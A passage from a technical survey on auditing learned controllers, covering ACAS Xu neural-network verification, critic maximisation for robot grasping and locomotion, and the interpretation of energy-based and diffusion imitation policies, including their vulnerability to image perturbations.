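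The full design also allows for sensor error. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu considers several possible states and averages each advisory's score over them, weighted by probability. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right. In one state, clear of conflict has a cost of 4, a strong left turn 9 and a strong right turn 1. In the other, the costs of the two turns are swapped. Clear of conflict doesn't have the lowest cost in either state, but its average cost is 4, while each strong turn averages 5. If the weak turns average more than 4, the system chooses clear of conflict, even though φ₃ holds in both states. An auditor could close this gap by proving that one particular turn has a lower cost than clear of conflict throughout the box, because averaging preserves an inequality between the same two advisories. The design also adjusts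 the scores with further costs during operation, which a proof about the raw outputs doesn't cover.

Checking a flight means checking the whole loop, in which an advisory changes the aircraft's course, the new course changes the inputs, and the networks run again. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this under generous assumptions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows every advisory at once. Their method runs backwards:

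1. Divide all collision states into small cells. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep the states where the networks really give that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active.

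If a chain reaches the outer limit, it describes a flight that begins safely and ends in a collision. Bak and Tran replayed such chains without rounding and usually found a collision in the original system in under a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approached from behind, and the protected aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the final advisory switched from weak left to strong right just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both angles represent the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite extremes.

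Simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 collisions per batch, mostly between a slow protected aircraft and a fast intruder. None of the 150 million same-altitude simulations ended in a collision with the protected aircraft flying faster than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

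Bak and Tran also proved that a system that rounds its inputs is safe when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cells, which took about 32 minutes. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that such a proof is about a surrogate. They are right about the original networks, but Bak and Tran suggest building the rounding into the aircraft, and then the proof would apply to the system in use. The advice would probably be slightly worse, and the system would in effect be a lookup table again. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, have since proposed the full loop as a benchmark for other tools.

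### Making one decision count for the whole flight

Teuber and colleagues connect the two kinds of verification. They start from a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are permitted in each state but not which one to take. For example, a car following another might always be allowed to brake, but allowed to accelerate only if it could still avoid a crash afterwards. Researchers can use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with physical motion, to prove that any controller obeying the envelope stays safe for an unlimited time.

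The proof relies on an invariant, a set of states that contains no collisions and that no permitted action can leave. The verifier then only has to show that, in every state inside the invariant, the network chooses an action the envelope permits. Like φ₃, this requirement applies to a single decision, but if every decision meets it, the system stays inside the invariant forever. The conditions have curved boundaries, which standard verifiers can't handle, so the researchers approximated them with straight pieces and checked any apparent counterexample exactly.

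They applied the method to a related family of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, with nine possible advisories and 270 ReLUs per network. For intruders in level flight, they tested eight cases, each with a different previous advisory. The two cases following "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one unsafe case, the network reversed an earlier advisory to climb and told the pilot to descend, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

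The analysis ignores clear-of-conflict advisories, so a "safe" result doesn't rule out a collision after the system wrongly issues such an advisory. When the researchers allowed intruders to climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the two "safe" cases.

### What the proofs depend on

The five inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles. Nobody can write it as a range for each pixel of a camera image, and several image benchmarks at VNN-COMP test only whether a label stays the same under small changes to a chosen picture. An agent that plans in a latent space poses the same problem. Dividing the inputs into cells also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With ten values per input, five inputs have 100,000 combinations and 50 inputs have 10⁵⁰.

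The choice is simple to verify because ACAS Xu has only five actions. "Some advisory scores better than clear of conflict" means that at least one of four inequalities holds. If the action is a continuous movement, the requirement becomes "for every state, some movement scores better than the forbidden one", and the verifier has to search over movements within its search over states. However, some critics have a form that allows exact maximisation over continuous actions.

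Without known dynamics, an auditor could still prove φ₃ but not that a flight is safe. Bak and Tran could write an aircraft's turn as a short set of equations, which isn't possible for a robot handling cloth or food. A learned world model could replace the equations, but the proof would then show only that the model predicts no collision.

ACAS Xu also had a table of reference answers, so when Reluplex found the counterexample to φ₈, Katz and colleagues could compare the network's choice with the table's. A critic trained on a robot's own experience has no such table. A counterexample would show that the critic breaks a written requirement, but not whether the requirement itself needs correcting, as φ₂ did.

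## Critics maximised over continuous robot actions

ACAS Xu can score all five of its advisories, but a robot arm has infinitely many possible movements, so its controller can't score them all. The usual solution is to train a second network, called an actor, to output actions that the critic scores highly. An actor is an explicit policy, and it can settle on a poor action even when the critic's scores are accurate. Some researchers have therefore left out the actor and search directly for actions that the critic scores highly.

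### Grasping with QT-Opt

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, trained robot arms at Google to pick objects out of a bin using a critic and no actor. The critic has 1.2 million parameters, and its inputs describe both the situation and a candidate action:

- an image from a camera over the robot's shoulder
- whether the gripper is open, and its height above the bin floor
- a proposed movement in three dimensions and a rotation about the vertical axis
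- commands to open the gripper, close it or end the attempt

The reward for an attempt is 1 if the gripper holds an object above a certain height at the end and 0 otherwise, minus 0.05 for each earlier step. The critic's output for a movement is therefore roughly the chance that the robot eventually grasps an object if it makes that movement now and keeps choosing high-scoring movements afterwards.

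Seven robots collected 580,000 grasp attempts over four months. To choose a movement, a robot uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). It scores 64 candidates, then samples and scores 64 more based on the best six, so each decision takes 128 scores. On objects absent from the training data, a critic trained only on the stored data led to successful grasps in 87% of attempts. After the robots made another 28,000 attempts using the latest critic, the success rate was 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues think the extra attempts corrected over-optimistic values, because when the search picked a movement with an inflated score, the robot tried it and the failure went into the training data.

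### What the values show

An auditor can hold the camera image fixed, vary the movement and colour each point on a map of the bin by the value of moving the gripper there. Kalashnikov and colleagues note that values may be high for movements towards objects and low for movements towards the gaps between them. The auditor can check whether the high values follow an object when someone moves it, or what happens to them when a human hand is in the bin.

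The movement consists of three distances and an angle, so such a map of two distances holds the rest fixed, and its peak may be much lower than the highest peak on the full landscape. A complete grid with 20 settings for each of the four numbers has 160,000 points for every combination of gripper commands. That is too many for a robot to score while moving. An auditor could score them offline, though even this grid could miss a narrow peak.

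An auditor also can't tell from an action's value why the critic assigned it. Many of QT-Opt's failures involved a soft toy octopus. The robot lifted it by a tentacle and ended the attempt, and the toy slipped out as the arm rose further. An auditor could confirm that ending the attempt had a high value at that moment, but not whether the critic had misjudged the grip or had learned that a lifted object usually stays lifted.

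The critic learned to predict the result of an automated check for successful grasps, which isn't quite the same as predicting a grasp. The check compared a photo of the bin before the robot dropped its object back in with one taken afterwards, and counted a grasp if enough pixels had changed. Of 28 apparent failures in the final test, three were successful grasps that the check had missed.

### Why the highest value is hard to find

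In a cluttered bin, each object can create its own peak in the critic's score, so an agent that follows the slope upwards may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Random sampling can miss the highest peak too. If the best grasps occupy 1% of CEM's starting distribution, there is a 53% chance that none of the first 64 candidates is among them, and the second round then concentrates on the best of those candidates. Finding the exact maximum of a ReLU network is NP-hard, as is verifying one.

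In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) plotted how critics' scores vary across actions for simulated pendulums and a one-legged hopping robot. In their restricted tasks, only actions inside certain spheres have any effect, as if the rest were unsafe. The plots for these tasks show several separate peaks, and in one plot a fully trained actor is stuck on a peak that isn't the highest. In the ordinary hopping task, an uphill path leads to the highest peak.

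Their remedy is to train several actors in sequence and let the critic choose among their proposals. Each new actor climbs a modified landscape:

Ψ(s, a) = the larger of Q(s, a) and Q(s, a†)

where a† is the best action proposed so far. Every peak lower than Q(s, a†) disappears into a flat plain, so the new actor can't get stuck on it. In a comparison on simulated locomotion, adding actors raised the return (the total reward) from 1,108 to 3,517, and the time per decision from 0.062 to 0.122 seconds.

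Part of that gain comes from training, because better actions also produce better data. To isolate the effect of the search, Jain and colleagues removed two of a trained agent's three actors without changing the critic, and performance fell sharply. On the unrestricted tasks, where the landscapes are simple, the extra actors made little difference.

An auditor can separate the two sources of error with a short calculation. Let Q be the critic and Q* the true value, let a* be the action that is really best, and let â be the one the agent takes. The regret, Q*(a*) − Q*(â), is at most

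[max Q − Q(â)] + [Q*(a*) − Q(a*)] + [Q(â) − Q*(â)]

The three terms are how much the critic undervalues the best action, how much it overvalues the chosen action, and the search gap. Better maximisation shrinks only the search gap and can increase the overvaluation by finding a false optimum.

### Computing the exact maximum

*CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) reduces the search gap to zero for small critics, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. It rewrites the maximisation as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programs and prove that the answer is optimal.

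Take a single ReLU, z = max(0, x), where x is the weighted sum entering the unit. The program first needs a lower limit L and an upper limit U for x over all permitted actions, with L below 0 and U above it. It then adds a switch ζ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

z ≥ x, z ≥ 0, z ≤ x − L(1 − ζ), z ≤ Uζ

If ζ is 0, the last constraint forces z to be 0, which is possible only if x is at most 0. If ζ is 1, the third constraint becomes z ≤ x, so z must equal x. Either way z is exactly the ReLU's output. Chaining these constraints through the layers describes the whole critic.

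A critic with one ReLU shows what this achieves. Let the action a lie between 0 and 1, and let

Q(a) = 1 − a + 3 × max(0, 2a − 1)

With the unit off, a is at most 0.5 and Q = 1 − a, which has a maximum of 1 at a = 0. With the unit on, Q = 5a − 2, which has a maximum of 3 at a = 1. The solver returns a = 1 and a proof that no action scores above 3. An agent that started at a = 0.2 and followed the slope upward would have ended at a = 0.

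The drawback is computing time. The critics in the main experiments had 48 hidden units, each of which can be on or off, so a solver might have to consider about 280 trillion combinations in the worst case. Solvers rule out most of them early, and the median solution took between 71 and 264 milliseconds on the harder tasks. Ryu and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend the encoding to convolutional networks, but the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and a critic for camera images has far more than 48 of them.

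Exact maximisation during training helped on some tasks and hurt on others. For the hopping robot with actions limited to ±0.5, it averaged a return of 412, compared with 342 for gradient ascent and 343 for CEM. For a simulated humanoid limited to ±0.25, it averaged only 460, compared with 623 for gradient ascent and 530 for CEM. Results varied widely between runs, but Ryu and colleagues suspect that the small critic was too inaccurate for the humanoid, so maximising it exactly hindered learning.

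To save time, the agents that earned these returns acted through a separate network trained to approximate the maximum. An auditor's proof about the critic's best action would therefore not have covered the actions they took.

An auditor can use the solver even on an agent that plans in some other way. If CEM returns an action with a value of 0.80 and the solver, stopped early, has proved that no action exceeds 0.85, the search gap in that situation is at most 0.05. If the agent itself uses the solver, the solver can take linear limits on the agent's movements as constraints.

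A proof for a whole range of situations is harder, because the best action changes with the situation. One shortcut is to compare every forbidden movement with a single safe one, such as staying still. The solver looks for a situation in which some forbidden movement scores at least as high as staying still. If there is none, an agent that maximises exactly will never choose a forbidden movement in that range. If the solver finds one, the result is inconclusive, because another safe movement might score higher than both.

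### Building the maximum into the critic

Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, avoid the search by restricting the critic's form. In their method, Q3C, one network proposes N actions for the current situation, called control points, and another gives each a value. The value of any other action is a weighted average of these:

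Q(a) = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (|a − aᵢ|² + c(q_max − qᵢ))

Here aᵢ is a control point, qᵢ its value, q_max the highest of the values and c a smoothing constant. Each action's score is a weighted average of the qᵢ, so no action scores above q_max. At the control point with the highest value, both terms in the denominator of its weight are 0, so the weight becomes infinite and the average equals q_max. The agent can therefore find the maximum by comparing the N values qᵢ.

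Suppose there are control points at −0.5 and 0.5, with values 0.4 and 0.9, and c is 0.1. The formula gives the action 0 a value of 0.67 and the action 0.5 a value of 0.9, the highest of any action. At −0.5 it gives 0.42 instead of 0.4, because smoothing slightly changes the values at control points other than the highest.

The table gives average returns over ten training runs. TD3 is a standard method with an actor. NAF uses a critic that is quadratic in the action, so a formula gives its single peak.

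| Task | TD3 | NAF | Q3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,113 | 501 | 3,206 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 | 3,532 | 9,469 |
| Ant | 5,168 | −18 | 3,698 |
| Hopper, restricted | 1,407 | 462 | 1,974 |
| HalfCheetah, restricted | 2,277 | 4,867 | 4,358 |
| Inverted pendulum, restricted | 783 | 910 | 1,000 |

Q3C performs about as well as TD3 on two of the ordinary tasks and much worse on Ant. It does better than TD3 on all the restricted tasks, although both have standard deviations above 1,100 on the restricted Hopper. NAF's lead on the restricted HalfCheetah suggests that a single peak was enough for that task.

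The control points are a complete list of the actions the agent can choose in a given situation, so an auditor has no random seed or search budget to record. A verifier could also check a range of situations, much as Reluplex did for ACAS Xu, by searching for one in which the highest-valued control point lies in the forbidden region. It would also have to cover the network that proposes the control points, since they move as the situation changes.

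That network serves some of the function of an actor. If it proposes no point near a good action, the critic can't represent a peak there, and the critic's exact maximum will be somewhere else. Korkmaz and colleagues found that control points tended to cluster at the edges of the action range, so they added a penalty for points close together. Without the penalty, the return on HalfCheetah dropped from 9,469 to 5,283.

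### Critics that rank a pretrained policy's samples

Much recent work pairs a critic with a vision-language-action model, a large network trained on robot demonstrations that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model is an explicit policy, but it can produce different movements from the same input. Engineers leave its weights unchanged, draw N samples, score each with the critic and execute the highest-scoring one. The model acts as a policy prior. Finding the maximum among N candidates is trivial, and logging them all gives a complete search trace.

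A critic can help even when it chooses between only two samples. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic for each task on 100 attempts by the pretrained policy π0.5, labelled only as successes or failures. On four simulated tasks, using the critic to choose between two samples raised the success rate from 78.8% to 82.3%. Choosing at random, as a control, gave 77.5%. Random choice is statistically the same as taking one sample, so the 1.3-point difference is noise, and the critic's 3.5-point gain is less than three times as large. On three real-robot tasks the gain was much bigger, from 44.7% to 67.3%.

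Ranking can also fail badly. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) applied it to another pretrained policy, MolmoAct2, and success fell from 83% to 1% on one set of simulated tasks and from 65.8% to 0.2% on another. They attribute this to over-optimisation of a critic that was reliable only near its training data, even though every candidate came from the policy itself. The same critics did no harm when the researchers used the critics' gradients to nudge the policy's movements, and success on the first set was about 84%.

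A common check on critics might not have caught the problem. Kim and colleagues showed, for a different policy, that successful attempts received higher values than failed ones and that the values rose as a task progressed. A critic could pass this check by detecting from the image that a task was nearly finished, even if it ranked the possible next movements poorly. To test the ranking, an auditor has to execute several candidate actions from the same starting state.

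*CriticJEPA* (2026) describes such a test in a simulated maze, for a model that predicts how far from the goal each plan will end. At 300 states, the researchers executed eight candidates from each of several sources. On average, the true distance exceeded the prediction by 1.9 for recorded actions, by 17.4 for plans found by gradient search and by 1.2 for proposals from a goal-directed generator. A critic's measured accuracy therefore applies only to the source of candidates used in the test.

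Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, found that ranking with a critic improved performance even on unseen tasks, provided the training tasks were varied enough. They alternated between collecting new attempts and retraining the critic, which may have corrected inflated values as QT-Opt's extra grasps did. The tasks also differed from Kim and colleagues', so comparing the two studies doesn't show why ranking worked in one and failed in the other.

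Some recent methods do not automatically execute the top-scoring candidate. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) presents a method that scores eight candidates by how close they are to recorded successful actions, then weights them by score. Park (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies*, discards any candidate whose value is unusually far above the others and executes the best of the rest. With this rule, a single critic raised π0.5's success rate from 49.7% to 59.2% on 18 simulated tasks. The usual cut-off for such outliers is the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. If eight candidates score 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.57, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.95, the cut-off is about 0.71, and the robot executes the candidate at 0.61. This is sensible if 0.95 is a false optimum, but the rule also discards the best candidate when it really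 is much better than the others.

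## Robots that imitate by minimising an energy or removing noise

The critics in the previous section learned from rewards or from records of which attempts succeeded. Imitation learning needs only demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot through a task. Implicit Behavioral Cloning (IBC), by Florence and colleagues, uses demonstrations to train an energy E(s, a). Diffusion Policy, which has since become more common, learns only the slope of such an energy. Demonstrations rarely include failures, so an auditor has to establish what a low energy means before treating it as a sign of safety.

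### Learning from right and wrong answers

A network trained only to give demonstrated actions a low energy could do so by giving every action a low energy. IBC therefore adds wrong answers. For each demonstrated pair (s, a), the training program samples other actions ã₁, …, ã_M, called negatives, and minimises a loss known as InfoNCE:

loss = −log [exp(−E(s, a)) / (exp(−E(s, a)) + Σ exp(−E(s, ãⱼ)))]

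The fraction is the probability of picking the demonstrator's action from a set containing it and the negatives. If that action has an energy of 1 and three negatives have energies of 3, 3 and 4, the fraction is 0.76 and the loss is 0.28. Training lowers the energy of the demonstrator's action and raises the energies of the negatives. Florence and colleagues typically used 256 negatives per demonstration. In the simplest version, they spread them evenly over the range of actions in the data plus a small margin.

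Adding 10 to all four energies leaves the loss at 0.28, because the same factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. InfoNCE determines the differences between energies within one situation but not their overall level, so an energy of 5 could belong to the best action in one situation and a terrible one in another.

### A choice between left and right

Suppose a robot has to go round an obstacle, and the demonstrators went left (a = −1) half the time and right (a = 1) the other half. A regression network, which outputs one action and learns from squared error, minimises

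½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

This is lowest at a = 0, which sends the robot straight into the obstacle. The energy (a² − 1)² is 0 at both demonstrated actions, a = −1 and a = 1, and 1 at a = 0, so a search for its minimum returns left or right.

Regression also has trouble when each situation has only one right answer. Let x be the robot's position relative to the obstacle's centre, and suppose demonstrators go right if x is positive and left if it is negative. The output of a continuous network has to pass through every value between −1 and 1 as x changes sign, so for some positions it steers down the middle. The energy

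E(x, a) = (a² − 1)² − xa

is continuous as well, but its lowest point jumps. At x = 0.01, right has an energy of −0.01 and left 0.01, and at x = −0.01 they swap.

Florence and colleagues prove that a continuous energy can represent rules with such jumps, including rules with several right answers. They also prove that if the error in a suitable energy is small enough, the chosen action will be close to one that is right in a very similar situation. The robot might switch from right to left slightly too early, but it wouldn't steer between them. This guarantee requires a limit on the error at every point, so it wouldn't cover an energy with a deep pit like the one in the first section. It also doesn't show that training will find a suitable energy or that the planner will find its minimum.

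A correct action can also disappear from the robot's behaviour. If going left and going right are equally good but a tiny error raises the energy of going left, an exact search will always choose right. An auditor who never sees the robot go left therefore can't conclude that the demonstrators avoided it.

IBC did much better than regression on a real robot arm. In pushing a block into a fixture with a tolerance of 1 mm, IBC had a success score of 83%, compared with 7% for regression, over 60 trials each. In sorting eight blocks by colour, the scores were 48% and 20%. Regression did better on a simulated hammering task, where it scored −38 and IBC scored −133.

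### Three ways to find the minimum

Florence and colleagues tried three planners:

- The first draws 16,384 actions at random and resamples them, favouring those with low energy. It adds noise to the survivors and repeats with half as much noise. After three rounds it returns the candidate with the lowest energy. This is close to the cross-entropy method, but the noise follows a fixed schedule, whatever the spread of the best candidates.
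- The second works on one dimension of the action at a time, with a separate energy network for each.
- The third is Langevin sampling, which takes noisy steps down the energy's slope.

On a test task with 2,000 demonstrations, the first planner failed once actions had more than five dimensions, while the other two were reliable up to 16. Langevin sampling is slow. In one benchmark, training with it ran at 18 steps per second, compared with 101 for regression.

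The details of the Langevin step affect how an auditor should read the energy. Ta, Cousineau and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies*, point out that the step in IBC departs from the standard formula:

standard: a ← a − (λ/2)∇E + √λ ω

IBC: a ← a − (λ/2)∇E + λ ω

Here ∇E is the slope of the energy, λ the step size and ω random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in the standard version. If ω has the same standard deviation in IBC and λ is 0.01, the noise is a tenth as large as it should be. In a long run with small steps, the actions would then follow exp(−100E) instead of exp(−E). An action with an energy 0.05 lower than another's would be about 150 times as likely, instead of 1.05 times. An auditor who calculated probabilities from the energies with the textbook formula would therefore greatly underestimate how strongly the robot favours low-energy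 actions.

### How negatives shape the energy

Ta and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute expected the standard formula to improve training, but the incorrect one worked better. On some tasks they reduced its noise even further, so that the negatives fell very close to the demonstrated actions. This creates a deep, narrow valley around each demonstration. They argue that these valleys help by tying the action tightly to the situation, but say that a better theoretical explanation is still needed.

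The energy may rise steeply beside a demonstrated action only because the training program put negative examples there. The neighbouring action could be just as safe, so an auditor should be cautious about treating the rise as a sign of danger.

Several of the team's other fixes failed. In one, they trained a single energy function on situations and actions jointly. It fitted the demonstrations within a few epochs but did very poorly in new situations, because training had treated every unseen situation as a wrong answer.

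Singh, Tu and Sindhwani (2023), in *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies*, prove that IBC's training objective is in general biased, even with unlimited data. They cite four other studies that found it unstable. A case with two actions shows where the bias comes from. Suppose demonstrators choose A 80% of the time and B 20%. With independent negatives, the energy that minimises InfoNCE satisfies

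exp(−E(s, a)) ∝ p(a | s) / q(a | s)

where p is how often demonstrators take the action and q is how often it appears as a negative. If the negatives are half A and half B, exp(−E) is four times as large for A, which is correct. If the negatives are themselves 80% A, the two energies come out equal and the preference for A is lost. The remedy is to replace −E(s, a) in the loss with −E(s, a) − log q(a | s), and the same for each negative. This restores the ratio of four to one for any q that covers both actions.

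Uniformly sampled negatives avoid the bias without a correction, but they are too easy to reject when actions have many dimensions. Almost every random movement of a 12-jointed robot is obviously wrong, so the network learns little from it. Singh and colleagues therefore train a second, simpler generative model to propose harder negatives. Their energy-based policies were competitive with diffusion policies, and sometimes better, at planning paths around obstacles and pushing blocks. So IBC's later poor results are better evidence against its training objective than against energy-based policies in general.

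### Diffusion Policy

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, avoid negatives altogether. Their training program takes a demonstrated sequence of actions, adds a random amount of noise to it, and trains a network to predict that noise from the noisy actions, the camera images and the noise level k. To act, the robot starts with pure noise and repeats

A ← α(A − γ ε(s, A, k) + fresh noise)

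where A is the whole sequence of actions, ε is the predicted noise, and α and γ are fixed in advance for each level. The robot executes the first part of the resulting sequence and then plans again, as in model predictive control.

Subtracting the predicted noise amounts to taking a gradient step that lowers an energy E(s, a). The log-probability of an action is −E(s, a) − log Z(s). Z(s) does not depend on the action, so it drops out of the gradient with respect to the action. The network therefore never has to estimate Z(s), which the negative samples in IBC were meant to approximate.

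There is a different landscape at each noise level. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policy* (2025) describes diffusion models as energy-based models perturbed by noise, and uses this connection to train a diffusion policy from a critic instead of demonstrations. In the obstacle example, noise with a spread of σ around the two demonstrated actions gives, up to a constant,

E_σ(a) = a² / (2σ²) − log cosh(a / σ²)

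With σ = 2, the only valley is at 0, in the middle of the obstacle. When σ falls below 1, this valley splits in two, and at σ = 0.3 the two valleys are near −1 and 1. A robot that stopped removing noise too early would steer towards the obstacle. The starting noise and the fresh noise together determine which side of the obstacle the robot ends up on, so an auditor needs a record of both to replay a decision. The intermediate sequences are also useful as a search trace.

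Chi and colleagues tested a similar choice with a robot that could push a T-shaped block from the left or the right. Diffusion Policy used both routes across runs but kept to one within each run, while IBC favoured one route. Across 15 tasks, Diffusion Policy improved on earlier methods by an average of 46.9%. On real robots, a faster sampler called DDIM cut the denoising steps from 100 to 10, so each plan took about a tenth of a second.

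The network returns only a direction, so an auditor can find out which way it would move any candidate action, but not whether one candidate is better than another. Adding up the slopes along a path between two candidates would give their difference in energy if the network's outputs were the slopes of a single surface, but nothing in the training forces them to be. For example, if an action has two coordinates and the network outputs (−a₂, a₁), the slopes along one trip round the unit circle add up to 2π. On a single surface they would add up to zero, because the trip ends where it started.

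### Bringing back a single number

Two newer methods train a network that outputs an energy and calculate the slope from that energy. In *EBT-Policy* (Davies, Huang and colleagues, 2025), training starts from a random action sequence, takes six or more steps down the slope, and penalises the distance from the demonstrated sequence after each step. This training needs no negative examples. After training, the robot takes up to 20 steps to choose its actions and stops early if the slope is nearly zero.

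EnergyFlow, the method in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), has the same training objective as a diffusion policy but requires the predicted noise to come from the slope of an energy. This rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Using an energy adds little time per decision. With ten steps, EnergyFlow took 9.8 milliseconds per decision and fitted a square nut onto a rod in 94% of attempts. A diffusion policy with 20 DDIM steps took 9.1 milliseconds and succeeded in 90%.

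Both teams tested on the same four simulated tasks, and their success rates (in per cent) disagree about which method is better.

| Tested by | Method | Lift | Can | Square | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | Diffusion Policy | 100 | 100 | 92 | 44 |
| Davies and colleagues | EBT-Policy | 100 | 100 | 98 | 68 |
| Ji and colleagues | Diffusion Policy | 100 | 99.2 | 93.5 | 77.2 |
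| Ji and colleagues | EBT-Policy | 96.2 | 88.6 | 78.4 | 58.6 |
| Ji and colleagues | EnergyFlow | 100 | 100 | 95.3 | 84.2 |
| Ji and colleagues | IBC | 70.9 | 30.8 | 10.2 | 0 |

Each team's own method did at least as well as its rivals on every task. Davies and colleagues report the maximum success rate, and Ji and colleagues report the mean of three training runs. Their results differ most for Diffusion Policy on Tool Hang, where the robot must insert a hook and hang a tool on it. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their diffusion results are lower than the original ones, which they attribute to different settings. They also say Diffusion Policy is still more stable in training and better at sampling several alternatives.

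Their claim about speed also depends on the settings. They report that EBT-Policy can succeed with two steps where Diffusion Policy needs 100, and that a ten-step diffusion policy failed completely on all four tasks. But Chi and colleagues ran real robots with ten DDIM steps, and the 20-step policy that Ji and colleagues tested worked well.

### Does the energy measure uncertainty?

Davies and colleagues interpret EBT-Policy's energy as a measure of the robot's uncertainty. If they are right, an auditor could anticipate problems by monitoring that one value. Their main evidence is a series of 12 frames from the Tool Hang task. The energy was high after the robot missed the hook, then dropped as the robot recovered and tried again. They saw such retries in repeated runs, although the demonstrations contained none.

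The retries are interesting, but 12 frames can't show how well energy predicts failure. The energy might be higher during some phases of the task, even in successful runs. A proper test would record the energy in many successful and failed runs, choose a threshold using half of them, and count the detections and false alarms in the other half.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the energy measures uncertainty. At each step, EBT-Policy moves its candidate by η exp(E)∇E, where η is a base step size. This equals η times the slope of exp(E), so adding a constant to exp(E) in any one situation changes neither the steps nor the training loss. Suppose exp(E) is 1 at the best action and 3 at a poor one, so that the energies are 0 and 1.1. If training had added 10 to both values of exp(E), the energies would be 2.4 and 2.6. From the same starting point, each step would lead to the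 same candidate, although the robot might stop searching earlier because the slope of E would be smaller. Someone reading the energy would nevertheless think the robot far less certain. Training could still happen to produce higher energies in unfamiliar situations, but the objective doesn't require it.

Davies and colleagues also suggest that a landscape with several minima indicates uncertainty. In the obstacle example, both minima are safe. Several minima show that the demonstrators might have done different things, but the robot may still be unlikely to fail.

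Ji and colleagues address the problem of levels directly. They assume that demonstrators take an action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, Q*. An ideal energy then satisfies

E(s, a) = −Q*(s, a) / α + c(s)

where α is a constant and c(s) is an unknown amount that depends only on the situation. Within one situation c(s) cancels, so the energies rank the actions correctly. Between situations it doesn't, and the comparison is ambiguous.

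They saw the effect when they used the energy as a reward to train new agents. With the raw energy, learning soon stalled. They then subtracted the average energy of 16 random actions in the same situation, which removes most of c(s), and the agents did nearly as well as others trained on a carefully designed reward. An auditor could also use this corrected energy to measure how strongly the robot prefers its chosen action to random ones, though that preference can be strong even in a hopeless situation.

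Comparisons between actions in the same situation also have a margin of error. If the learned slope is never wrong by more than η, the difference in energy between two actions is wrong by at most η times the distance between them. With η = 0.1 and actions 2 apart, an auditor can trust the ranking if the energies differ by more than 0.2. Establishing η is hard because it is the largest error anywhere, and tests on a sample of actions can miss it.

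An energy can measure the risk of failure if engineers train it on failures. *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot with several trained controllers. Before acting, the robot has to choose a controller and a goal for it, and the energy of each pair is

E = −log F − log C

F is the estimated probability of getting through the next second without a fall or other failure, and C is the probability of then being close enough to the target. The networks that compute F learn from both failed and successful runs. If the estimates are accurate, an energy of 0.1 means a 90% chance of success in any situation. An auditor can check this by counting how often the robot succeeds when the energy is near 0.1.

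### Small changes to the camera image

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, tested five imitation methods against slightly altered images. For each trained policy, they computed one fixed pattern designed to cause errors and added it to every camera image. No pixel changed by more than 6.25% of its range. The table shows success rates without and with the pattern, over 150 simulated attempts.

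| Method | Lift a cube | Put a can in a bin | Fit a square nut on a rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| VQ-BET | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |
| IBC | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |

LSTM-GMM and VQ-BET are explicit policies. LSTM-GMM combines a network that has memory and several bell curves over actions, while VQ-BET chooses from a learned set of movement codes.

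Kalra and colleagues conclude that the implicit methods are more robust than the explicit ones, though still highly vulnerable. The evidence that they are more robust comes almost entirely from the cube task. On the other two tasks, IBC hardly ever succeeded even with normal images, so attacks could barely lower its success rate, and Diffusion Policy's success rate collapsed. On the cube task, VQ-BET did about as well as Diffusion Policy, and the results of both varied widely between runs. The table supports a claim about IBC on one easy task better than a general claim about implicit policies.

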